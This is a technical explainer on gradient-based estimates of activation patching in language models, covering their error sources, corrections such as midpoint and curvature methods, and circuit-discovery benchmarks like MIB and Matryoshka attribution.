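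Components just before a nonlinear function are also hard to estimate, even when they are small. Suppose the input to a ReLU neuron is −1 on the original prompt and 3 on the contrasting one. The slope with respect to the input is zero at −1, so the estimate is zero, even though the neuron's output rises from 0 to 3. Multiplying the change in output by the slope with respect to the output avoids the error from the neuron's own kink. Patching the input has exactly the same effect as patching the output, so it is better to use the output for the estimate, as Kramár and colleagues did. Keys and queries needed a special correction because they come just before softmax.

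Zhang and Wang trace most of the error they measured to how later layers respond to the patch. A neuron's own activation function also contributes to the error.

### Measuring the error directly

In January 2025, researchers still disagreed about how much these errors matter in practice. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review that combines the views of about 30 researchers, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe attribution patching and AtP\* as faster alternatives that "work well in practice". But elsewhere in the review, they say it is unclear whether either method is accurate enough, and they list efficient and accurate attribution as an open problem.

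Later studies have measured the error by comparing estimates with exact patching. Zhang and Wang did this for 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and divided it by the range of true effects.

| Task | Change to the prompt | Models tested | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | Names swapped | 5 | 15–22% |
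| Choosing a later year | One token replaced at random | 4 | 7–44% |
| Recalling a fact | One token replaced at random | 5 | 42–69% |

Errors of this size matter to anyone measuring how large an effect is, even if the ranking of components is still useful. The table doesn't show whether factual recall is inherently harder to estimate than the name task. Swapping two names is a milder change than inserting a random token, so the patch differences may have been smaller in the name task.

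The error also varies between models that do similar jobs. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in two models that control robots using camera images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, the estimated and exact effects had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, changing the direction in an instruction had a negative effect, but attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change tested. For the other changes, it was reasonably accurate in early layers but increasingly underestimated the effects in later ones.

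*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives a GPT-2 example in which four components accounted for 80% of the total error. On a single prompt, many components' errors had the same sign, and a component with a large error on some prompts tended to have a similar error on other prompts for the same task. Averaging over more prompts therefore doesn't remove these errors.

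## What do corrected gradient estimates recover, and what do they cost?

Activation patching finds the exact effect of patching one component in one forward pass. If a correction to attribution patching takes longer than that per component, activation patching gives a better answer sooner. A correction can therefore save time only by sharing computation among many components, which often changes what the method measures.

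### Averaging the slope along the path

Attribution patching uses only the slope at the original value, whereas a path method averages the slopes at several points on the way to the replacement value. The best-known path method is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 for scoring a network's inputs. For one component that moves from a to a + δ, the formula is

effect = δ × (average slope between a and a + δ).

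With enough points, this gives the exact effect, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In the toy network, the average slope between a = 3 and a = 4 is 6, which is how much y rises. Geiger and colleagues point out that integrated gradients can reproduce an exact intervention if the path ends at the value the intervention would set. For a single component, however, this takes several gradient calls to approximate what one forward pass computes exactly.

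The table shows how the number of gradients affects the estimate for the saturated attention head from the previous section. The head's score moves from −6 to 2, and the true increase in its attention weight is 0.878. We divide the path between the two scores into equal steps and take one gradient per step.

| Number of gradients | Taken at the start of each step | Taken at the middle of each step |
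|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.840 |
| 2 | 0.430 | 1.071 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.890 |
| 8 | 0.820 | 0.882 |

Going from four gradients to eight cuts the error from 0.128 to 0.058 for starting points, and from 0.012 to 0.003 for midpoints. Once the steps are small enough, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/S for starting points and 1/S² for midpoints, where S is the number of gradients. With very few gradients, the accuracy depends partly on where they happen to fall. Two midpoints do worse than one here because one of the two falls at a score of 0, where the curve is steepest, and its slope is used for half the path.

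Integrated gradients can also move all the components together, so that each gradient call contributes to every component's score. The scores then add up to the full change in the metric, a property called completeness, but they no longer measure the effect of patching each component alone. For example, suppose the components are the two factors in y = a · b, and we move a from 3 to 4 while moving b from 2 to 3. The slope with respect to a is b, which averages 2.5, and the slope with respect to b is a, which averages 3.5. Each factor increases by 1, so these averages are the scores, and they add up to 6, the full change in y. Changing only a would increase y by 2, and changing only b would increase it by 3. The remaining 1 comes from the interaction between the factors, and each score includes half of it.

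Path methods also lose part of the first advantage of small changes, because a point between two natural states may not be natural. For example, if the natural states lie on a circle of radius r, the midpoint between (r, 0) and (0, r) is only 0.71r from the centre. In an earlier example, raising a component by 0.5 activated a hidden ReLU unit and raised the metric by 2.4, although the gradient at the natural state was zero. The estimate from ten midpoint gradients along that path is exactly 2.4. This is the correct patching effect, but it comes from a pathway that no natural input uses.

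### A single gradient from the midpoint

When a slope changes at a steady rate, its value at the midpoint equals its average over the path. The toy network's slope at the midpoint, a = 3.5, is 6, so a single gradient there gives the exact effect. More generally, a midpoint gradient removes the second-order error, and the remaining error shrinks with the cube of the patch difference.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, November 2026) tested this by patching the whole residual stream at one position, starting with the final layer's output at the last position. Everything that affects the answer passes through this state, so patching it changes the metric by the full difference between the two runs. Many of the paper's test sets included every pair of prompts in both directions, and averaging over the two directions also cancels the second-order error of ordinary attribution patching.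 In the toy network, the slope predicts a change of 5 in one direction and −7 in the other, and the average size is the correct 6.

For such test sets, the theory predicts that the midpoint estimate's remaining error is half as large as attribution patching's and has the opposite sign. The signs were opposite in 880 of the 882 combinations of model and task where both errors were nonzero, and the median ratio of the midpoint error to the attribution patching error was −0.52.

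In six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, the midpoint gradient was closer to the exact effect than the starting-point gradient at 79 to 86% of the locations tested, depending on the model. Its estimates were typically 1 to 3% too large. The midpoint gradient can still fail badly when both ends of the path are saturated. If an attention score moves from 6 to −6, the estimated drop in the attention weight is 3, but the actual drop is only 0.995.

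Each location needs its own gradient call, because the network must run with that location set to its midpoint. Exact patching takes less computation if we only want the effect of the whole state. The gradient call also returns slopes for every direction and learned feature at that location, but the estimate for patching only one of them still has a second-order error. If a and b are two parts of one state, their midpoint slopes are again 2.5 and 3.5, but their separate effects are 2 and 3.

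### Adding the curvature

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang proposed a correction that stays at the original state. It adds the second-order term from Taylor's theorem, ½δᵀHδ, to the attribution patching estimate:

1. Compute the gradient g, keeping a record of the operations that produced it.
2. Differentiate g · δ with respect to the component. This gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ.
3. Multiply Hδ by δ, halve the result and add it to the original estimate.

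In the toy network, this raises the estimate from 5 to 6, the exact effect.

This correction uses only derivatives at a natural state, so it keeps the first advantage of small changes. But the curvature at one point may be a poor guide to the rest of the path. For the attention score that moves from −6 to 2, the correction raises the estimate from 0.020 to only 0.098, while the true change is 0.878. In the reverse direction, the correction makes the estimate worse. The slope alone predicts a change of −0.840, close to the true −0.878, but the corrected estimate is −3.40. Adding more terms wouldn't help, because the Taylor series of this curve converges only for moves shorter than 6.8 from a score of −6, or 3.7 from a score of 2, and both moves have length 8.

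Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and applies the correction at the start of each. The error in each step shrinks as 1/K³, so the total error over K steps shrinks as 1/K². For the move from −6 to 2, four steps give 0.949 and eight give 0.894. Like other path methods, this version passes through states that may not be natural.

Midpoint gradients do better in this example, since four of them already give 0.890. If the curvature changes at a steady rate, S midpoint gradients leave an error proportional to 1/(24S²), while K correction steps leave one proportional to 1/(6K²). A correction step takes two backward passes and a midpoint gradient takes one, so with the same number of backward passes, midpoint gradients should have one-sixteenth the error.

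### Local and network curvature

Some earlier fixes, including AtP\*'s correction for attention, deal with a nonlinearity right next to the patched component. Zhang and Wang tested whether the curvature of such nearby nonlinearities explains the error. For neurons, they compared the local curvature, which comes from the activation function, with the curvature of the metric through the whole network. The network curvature was 2 to 66 times larger across three model families, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with local curvature alone produced errors of more than 750%.

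The toy network shows that curvature can arise without a local source. The equation b = a − 1 is linear, and the product a · b is linear in each factor, but y has a curvature of 2 with respect to a because raising a raises both factors. An attention head's output has no activation function of its own, so any error in estimating its effect must come from later parts of the network.

For neurons, the comparison is less convincing. If a neuron has input z and output u = f(z), the chain rule splits the curvature of the metric M into two parts:

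M″(z) = M′(u) · f″(z) + M″(u) · f′(z)².

The first part of the curvature comes from the neuron's activation function and the second from later layers. Zhang and Wang's local correction uses f″(z) without multiplying it by M′(u), the slope of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. The correction therefore omits information that attribution patching already provides, and would do badly even if all the curvature were local.

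Their measurements suggest that the activation function strongly affects the error. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for neuron inputs but only 4% for neuron outputs. The second-order correction reduced the error for inputs to 12%. Estimating the same effect from the neuron's output therefore avoids more of the error than the correction does, with no extra computation.

### Detecting unreliable estimates

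The size of the second-order term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score,

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|g · δ|),

which is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. A high score means that the estimate is unreliable. In the toy network, R is 1/5 = 0.2, and the error is indeed 20% of the estimate. For the attention score that moves from −6 to 2, R is about 4, which correctly signals a problem but greatly understates it, since the true effect is more than 40 times the estimate.

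In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than 50%. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

In one success, the correction improved the estimate for an attention head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated names. The head's true effect on the name task was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The head's R was 1.32, and the correction raised its estimate to 0.404 and its rank to 12th.

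R contains the same curvature term as the correction, so once R is computed, adding the correction takes almost no further computation. Zhang and Wang propose computing R for every component and using it to choose which ones to correct, but it is more useful for choosing which ones to measure exactly or correct in several steps.

### Results from 124 million to 9 billion parameters

The table shows some of Zhang and Wang's results. It uses the previous section's error measure, which covers only the five heads with the largest true effects. The path method is integrated gradients with ten gradients, applied to one head at a time.

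| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction step | Five steps | Path method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, name task | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, name task | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling a fact | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name task | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not tested |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling a fact | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | not tested |

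The correction works very well for some combinations of model and task, and it helps typical heads more than the most important ones. Across all heads, one step typically reduced the error by 72 to 90% in the four models where this was measured. On Pythia-410M's name task, the patches were so large that one step overshot and more than doubled the error for the top five heads. Five steps brought that error slightly below its original level.

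The remaining errors are harder to explain. A path method applied to one head at a time should approach the exact patching effect as the steps get smaller. But on Pythia-410M's name task, its error was 17.3% with 10 gradients and 18.5% with 35. On factual recall, the error stayed above 30% in every model with every correction tested. Either these paths are too irregular for 35 steps to follow, or something other than curvature separates the estimates from the exact measurements. Such another source of error could also explain why five correction steps were no worse than ten path gradients, which use the same amount of compute, despite the theoretical advantage of midpoints. The two methods tied on seven of nine tasks, and the multi-step correction was more accurate on the other two.

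### How to count the cost

Zhang and Wang count backward passes per head per prompt: 1 for attribution patching, 2 for a one-step correction, 2K for a K-step correction and S for a path method with S gradients. This count understates the difference between attribution patching and a one-step correction, because attribution patching needs one backward pass for all the heads together, while an isolated correction needs a separate Hessian-vector product for each head. Even if all the heads share the first backward pass, each still needs its own second one, which takes about as long as two forward passes, while patching the head exactly takes one forward pass.

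With ten gradients per head, a path method needs 10,240 backward passes per prompt to cover the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, which takes about 25 days on one GPU for a whole task. Zhang and Wang call this infeasible and present their one-step correction as the practical alternative. But exact patching, the standard against which they measured every error, needs only 1,024 forward passes per prompt, which is 20 to 30 times less computation than the path method.

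Their appendix describes a faster version, which computes one Hessian-vector product for all the components together and gives each its share. In Pythia-410M, correcting every component took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 for attribution patching. But each component's share includes its interactions with all the others. In the product a · b, for example, both patch differences are 1 and the joint Hessian-vector product is (1, 1), so the correction raises the estimates from 2 and 3 to 2.5 and 3.5. The original estimates were already exact for changing one factor at a time.

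In large models, these interactions can be much larger than the curvature we want. Zhang and colleagues measured them for the attention heads of Qwen3-8B on the name task. For each head, they took the square root of the sum of its squared interactions with the other heads, then divided it by the head's own curvature. The median ratio was 5.8 in a group of 32 heads and 77 across all 1,152.

The interactions cancel on average if we flip the sign of each component's patch difference at random and repeat the calculation many times. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions. Reducing it to the size of a typical head's own curvature would therefore take about 77², or 6,000, Hessian-vector products, compared with 1,152 for computing the curvature of every head separately.

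Correction can also take longer than exact patching. On a factual task in Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches. In Gemma-2-9B, correcting 256 neurons in four steps took 132 seconds on the name task, while exact patching of all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 125 seconds. On factual recall, exact patching took 53 seconds. Part of the gap may come from how efficiently the software runs many patches in parallel.

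### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Another group of methods keeps the single backward pass but changes the slopes it uses. This takes almost no extra computation and serves every component at once. Relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, borrows its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* also gets its modified gradient from such rules, and lists three:

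- For an activation function, replace the slope with the output divided by the input.
- For a product of two activations, halve both slopes.
- For layer normalisation, treat the scale as a constant.

A GELU neuron with an input of 2 has an output of 1.95 and a slope of 1.09. The slope predicts that the output will fall by 2.17 if we set the input to zero. The ratio of output to input is 0.977, which predicts the correct fall of 1.95. Using the ratio is exact for setting the input to zero but not for other replacements. If we change the input to −2, the output falls by 2.00, while the ratio predicts 3.91 and the slope predicts 4.34.

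The rule for products also works better for removal than for other changes. In the toy network, halving both slopes reduces the total slope with respect to a from 5 to 2.5. If we lower a from 3 to zero, y falls by 6. The modified slope predicts a fall of 7.5, much closer than the original slope's 15. But if we raise a from 3 to 4, y rises by 6, and the modified slope predicts a rise of only 2.5, while the original slope predicts 5.

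*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* reports that, in RelP's experiments, modified gradients estimated patching effects in transformers better than ordinary gradients did. Zhang and Wang left RelP out of their comparison because it scores components of a different size, so their results don't show how RelP compares with a second-order correction.

They did test GIM, a method from Edin and colleagues that changes the backward pass through softmax. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to two positions that carry the same information. If the score of one position falls, softmax moves weight to the other, and the head's output stays the same. The ordinary gradient is therefore zero, which is correct for changing one score but doesn't show that the head depends on the information at the two positions together. GIM removes the part of the gradient that represents this shift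 in weight, so that both positions get credit.

This can help researchers find all the parts of a circuit, which is GIM's purpose, but it makes estimates of isolated effects less accurate. GIM had a larger error than attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, again measured on the five most important heads. On GPT-2 small's name task, the error was 18% with attribution patching and 55% with GIM. GIM was also worse at identifying the most important heads in 17 of 18 comparisons.

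A method can improve most estimates while making those for the most important heads worse. In a separate test on Pythia-410M that covered all the heads, GIM reduced the typical error from 4.4% to 2.6%, AtP\* reduced it to 2.9%, and the second-order correction reduced it to 1.0%.

### Learning from a few exact measurements

If attribution patching makes similar errors for many components, researchers can use a few exact patches to correct the other estimates. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues used this idea in a method called Guided-AP, which has one version for a single prompt and another for many prompts.

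For a single prompt, the method runs attribution patching on every neuron in a layer. It ranks the neurons by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups and runs exact patching on 64 neurons spread evenly across the groups. It also patches another 192 neurons, chosen for having the largest estimates. It then corrects the estimates for the remaining neurons using the median error from the 64 sampled neurons.

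Suppose five unmeasured neurons have errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and −0.01, which add up to 0.13 if we ignore their signs. If the sample gives a median error of 0.03, adding it to each estimate leaves errors of size 0.01, 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.04, or 0.06 in total. The fifth estimate gets worse, but the other four improve by more in total. The median works better than the mean because a few very large errors barely affect it.

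Zhang and colleagues tested Guided-AP on 100 groups of prompts for each of three tasks in Gemma-2-9B. The baseline used the same running time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. Guided-AP's average error was 17% lower than the baseline's on the name task, 26% lower on factual recall and 20% lower on subject–verb agreement. The reductions were 11 to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18% in Qwen3-32B.

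The correction requires a representative sample. Correcting the other neurons by the median error of the 256 with the largest estimates nearly doubled the error on two of the three Gemma tasks. The errors must also mostly have the same sign, but at least three-quarters of them did in only about half of the cases tested in Gemma.

These percentages are reductions in an already small error. On a subset of the Gemma prompts, attribution patching's errors totaled 1.4 to 1.8% of the combined size of the effects, and Guided-AP reduced this to 0.7 to 1.2%. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The correction is therefore more useful for measuring many small effects than for finding the largest ones.

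The version for many prompts learns a separate correction for each attention head. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 groups of prompts, then added each head's average error on those groups to its average estimate on 100 new groups. On factual recall, this reduced the error in the average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, without any exact patches on the new prompts. These reductions are relative to uncorrected attribution patching, so they aren't comparable with the 17 to 26% above.

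The same correction increased the error by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B and gave no clear improvement on subject–verb agreement. One likely reason is that the method measures a head on the prompts where its estimate is large, and the estimate's errors there may differ from those on other prompts. In the cases where the corrections help, the researchers project that they make up for the time spent learning them after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. For 100 prompts, patching the heads with the largest estimates was better in every case.

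### Comparing the methods

The table compares the work needed to estimate the separate effects of N components on one prompt. Halving a small patch difference cuts an error of order δ³ to about an eighth and an error of order δ² to about a quarter. Every method needs one more forward pass to run the contrasting prompt.

| Method | Work | Error | States visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 gradient call | Order δ² | Natural |
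| RelP or GIM | 1 modified gradient call | No general rule | Natural |
| One-step curvature correction | N Hessian-vector products | Order δ³ | Natural |
| K-step curvature correction | N × K Hessian-vector products | Order δ³/K² | Natural and partly patched |
| Path method, one component at a time | N × S gradient calls | Order δ³/S² with midpoints | Partly patched |
| Path method, all components together | S gradient calls | Includes interactions, however large S is | Between the two runs |
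| Midpoint gradient | 1 gradient call per location | Order δ³ for a whole state, δ² for its parts | Halfway to the patched state |
| Guided-AP, single prompt | 1 gradient call and 256 exact patches per layer | None for measured components, no general rule for the rest | Natural and patched |
| Activation patching | N forward passes | None | Patched |

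## Do gradient estimates find the components that matter in language models?

Researchers usually want a short list of the components that produce a behaviour, which they can then study or change. They rarely need the exact effect of every component. An estimate can be 30% too low without changing the list, as long as the component is still included.

### Circuits, edges and faithfulness

A circuit is a small set of components and the connections between them, called edges, that together produce a behaviour. Each attention head and feed-forward block in a transformer reads the sum of what earlier ones wrote to the residual stream, so it has an edge from every one of them. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*).

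Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour a circuit reproduces on its own. The experimenter runs the original prompt, but every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the contrasting prompt. If the metric is m in this run, b in the full model on the original prompt and b′ on the contrasting prompt, then

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′).

For example, if b is 5, b′ is −3 and the circuit alone gives 3, its faithfulness is 6/8 = 0.75. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out edges that work against the right answer.

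### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching builds a circuit from the first-order estimates described earlier:

1. Score every edge by multiplying the sender's patch difference by the gradient at the receiver's input, and average the scores over many pairs of prompts.
2. Keep the edges with the largest scores, ignoring their signs.
3. Remove dead ends, such as edges from a component that receives nothing from the rest of the circuit.
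4. Patch all the other edges and measure the circuit's faithfulness.

One gradient call per pair of prompts is enough for all 32,491 edges because a component's input is the sum of the contributions from its incoming edges. A small change to that input has the same effect on the metric whichever edge it comes from, so all the edges into a component share one gradient.

The metric needs a nonzero slope at the original state. Some researchers prefer KL divergence, which measures how far patching moves the model's whole output distribution from its normal one, because it works for any task. Gradient estimates can't use it at the original state because it is zero before patching and can't go below zero, so its slope there is zero and every edge would score zero. For some behaviours, choosing the metric is a research question in itself. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026),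 for example, checks that its metric tracks the behaviour it studies before using gradients to search for a circuit.

### Tests against circuits that people had found

In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared edge attribution patching with Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which patches edges one after another and removes those that barely affect the metric. They used three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already worked out by hand: the name task, choosing a later year, and completing the documentation of a Python function. They measured how well each method separated the known circuit's edges from the rest. Edge attribution patching did best on two tasks, and ACDC did best on the third when it used KL divergence.

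ACDC was not a very strong baseline. In *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a set of course notes, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) report that ACDC scored an average of 0.596 in its own evaluation, where guessing gives 0.5, and that an older method that learns which parts to keep scored 0.692. But ACDC passed a test that a gradient method failed. When researchers scrambled a network's attention matrices so that it should no longer be able to do a task, ACDC found no circuit that did the task well. The older method and the gradient method, which uses first-order estimates, both seemed to find one.

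Syed and colleagues also compared their estimates with exact patching on the documentation task, where the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, which they take to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as they should be. However, a weak correlation alone flattens the line. With an R² of 0.27, the slope would be √0.27, or about 0.52, even if the estimates and the exact effects had the same spread.

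The method can find a circuit despite such errors because it only has to put the right edges above the cut-off. Suppose four edges have true effects of 8, 3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the estimates are 4, 3.5, 0.5 and 0. The first estimate is off by half and the third is more than double the true effect, but the estimates and the true effects give the same two-edge circuit. In a real network, most edges have almost no effect on a given task, so even a large relative error usually leaves them below the cut-off. Errors matter most for edges near the cut-off, which is one reason circuits vary between samples of prompts.

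### Testing what the circuit does

Overlap with a known circuit is an imperfect test, since the known circuit may be wrong, and a few missing edges can matter more than all the others. Hanna and colleagues therefore measured faithfulness directly. They compared exact patching of every edge, edge attribution patching, and a path-based version of it that uses integrated gradients with five points and moves all the components together. They built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, sometimes up to 2,000, for each of six tasks in GPT-2 small.

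| Task | Attribution patching and the path version | Exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | Both level off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 | Quickly passes 0.8 |
| Gender stereotypes about jobs | Similar, and both eventually pass 0.8 | Better for circuits of up to 500 edges |
| Choosing a later year | Path version ahead by about 0.1 for small circuits | No clear advantage |
| Naming a capital's country | Path version ahead by at least 0.2 | No clear advantage |
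| Subject–verb agreement | Attribution patching fails completely below 1,000 edges | Avoids this failure |
| Naming a word's category | Path version far ahead | Less faithful than the path version with KL divergence |

Attribution patching failed on subject–verb agreement partly because it gave a low score to a single edge that the circuit needs, the one from the input to the first feed-forward block. It also chose many attention heads that received no input from the rest of the circuit. At 100 and 200 edges, removing dead ends left no circuit.

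The path version was better than attribution patching at picking out roughly the top 50 edges, and its scores correlated more strongly with the exact effects, always above 0.8. But its total error was sometimes larger, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with exact patching. Its success therefore did not come from estimating the size of each effect more accurately.

Moderate overlap between two circuits was a poor guide to their faithfulness on each other's tasks. The circuits for naming a country and naming a category had an overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task.

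### Why exact effects can give a poor circuit

Exact patching doesn't always give the most faithful circuit, because it measures the effect of replacing one edge while all the others keep their original values, whereas a test of faithfulness replaces nearly all the edges at once.

Suppose two heads can each supply the right answer, and the metric is 10a + 10b, capped at 10. Here a and b are each 1 when the corresponding head has its original output and 0 when it has its contrasting output. With both heads at 1, the sum is 20, so replacing either head alone leaves the metric at 10. Both heads therefore have an exact effect of zero and a gradient of zero. A circuit chosen by either score could leave out both heads, which would reduce the metric to 0.

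Integrated gradients avoids this problem. As both heads move together from 0 to 1, the slope for each is 10 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second. The average is 5, so each head scores 5 and both go on the list. This is probably part of why Hanna and colleagues' path version could beat exact patching.

Restoring one head at a time, starting from the contrasting prompt, would find these two heads, since each restores the full 10. But it would miss heads that only work together, because if the metric is 10ab, restoring either one alone leaves it at zero. No score for single components can fully describe both kinds of cooperation, because it doesn't specify which other components have to be present.

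### Circuits made of learned features

A list of heads and feed-forward blocks is hard to interpret because each component usually has several functions. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) instead used sparse autoencoder features as components, along with each autoencoder's reconstruction error. Attribution patching estimated the effects well except in the first feed-forward block and the early residual stream, where its estimates were too small. The team therefore used integrated gradients with ten points.

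Feature circuits with about 100 components explained most of Pythia-70M's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, and circuits with about 500 explained most of Gemma-2-2B's. Neuron circuits needed about 1,500 and 50,000 components, respectively, to explain half. This comparison favours the feature circuits, because each error term counts as one component but contains a whole vector of activations. Removing the error terms for the residual stream severely damaged the circuits. The tests also left the first third of each network intact, because the test sentences contained words absent from the sentences used to find the circuits.

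Marks and colleagues then used their circuits to change what a classifier relies on. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifiers learned to rely heavily on gender. Using gradient estimates, the researchers found 67 features that mattered to the Pythia classifier and 46 that mattered to the Gemma one. A person read examples of what activates each feature, judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to the profession, and removed those by setting them to zero. The table shows how often each classifier's answer matched the profession of the biography's subject, and how often it matched their gender, on a balanced test set.

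| Version | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Features judged irrelevant removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

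After retraining, the classifiers did as well as ones trained on balanced data, although the correction used no biographies of female professors or male nurses. This is strong evidence that the gradient estimates found features that the classifiers used. It is weaker evidence about human judgement, because the person removed 82% of the features on one list and 93% on the other. The random features came from the whole autoencoder, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse a random choice from the lists would have done.

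### A common benchmark

These studies used different tasks and measures, which made their methods hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, tests methods on the same four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are the name task, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the edges, and MIB combines their faithfulness into two scores:

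- **CPR** is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so higher is better. It rewards circuits that favour the right answer, even more strongly than the full model does.
- **CMD** is the area between that curve and 1, so zero is best. It rewards circuits that behave like the full model.

A circuit does well on CPR if it keeps the edges with the most positive scores, but to do well on CMD it must also keep edges that work against the right answer.

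*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on MIB. The table shows CPR for the three model-task pairs on which exact patching of every edge was also tested.

| Method | GPT-2 small, name task | Qwen2.5-0.5B, name task | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Edge attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
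| With integrated gradients | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Learned mask, starting from gradient scores | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Average of three gradient methods and the learned mask | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

A learned mask assigns every edge a weight between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the weights to preserve the behaviour with as few edges as possible. Unlike exact patching, this method measures each edge's effect while many other edges are missing. Integrated gradients did better than exact patching in both Qwen tests but worse in the GPT-2 test. Combining several methods worked best in all three.

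CMD separates the methods less clearly. A random choice of edges scores about 0.7, while plain edge attribution patching scores between 0.01 and 0.18 when it uses contrasting prompts. Integrated gradients helps on some tasks but not all. For example, on the harder set of science questions in Llama-3.1-8B, plain attribution patching scored 0.18, and the two versions with integrated gradients scored 0.22 and 0.37.

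One team improved its circuits by removing edges whose scores changed sign between samples of prompts. This gave some of the best CMD scores, but it failed on the simpler multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 0.45 against 0.09 for attribution patching (lower is better). Modified backward passes can also work for edges. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradients in two of MIB's best methods with RelP's and reports good results in Llama 3.1.

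### Learning the scores

Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues introduced in September 2026, learns a ranking of components that should work for circuits of every size. Every component starts with a score of zero. Each training step then does the following:

1. Choose a random budget k, the number of components to keep.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, by adding the same constant to every score and applying a sigmoid.
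3. Run the network with each component set to a mixture of the value it computes and its contrasting value, in proportion to its weight.
4. Use the gradient of the metric to raise the scores of components that help more than average, and lower the others.

For example, scores of 2, 0 and −2 become weights of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for a budget of 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for a budget of 2. A component with a higher score always keeps more of its own value, so the smaller circuits nest inside the larger ones, like the dolls the method is named after.

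Arora and colleagues prove that, with the simplest training rule, the method's scores after the first step are on average a version of integrated gradients that gives more weight to the middle of the path. Later steps measure each gradient with the less important components already partly replaced, so the scores adapt to changes in the rest of the circuit. When the components were whole heads and feed-forward blocks, learning raised the method's average CPR on MIB's validation prompts from 1.33 to 2.06.

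On the same prompts, integrated gradients with ten points scored 1.30 and GIM scored 1.31. Exact patching scored about 1.15 when it replaced one component at a time in the original run, but only 0.28 when it restored one at a time in the contrasting run, barely better than a random ranking's score of about 0.25. We would expect this gap if these behaviours need many components to work together. Exact patching took 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes per task, while Matryoshka attribution took 500 training steps.

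Plain attribution patching averaged only 0.46, but a second version scored between 0.77 and 0.95 on the ten combinations of model and task where the researchers tested it. The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as Matryoshka attribution did, but ranked feed-forward blocks differently. Hanna and colleagues' failed circuit for subject–verb agreement was also weak on feed-forward blocks.

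The advantage in CPR is larger for edges. Arora and colleagues report an average of 5.6 on MIB's official leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry. They also measured compactness, which is how often a circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one, averaged over circuit sizes with more weight on small circuits. The table shows averages over the 12 combinations of model and task in the validation data.

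| Method for ranking edges | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| Edge Pruning, a learned mask | 2.53 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 6.59 | 0.83 |
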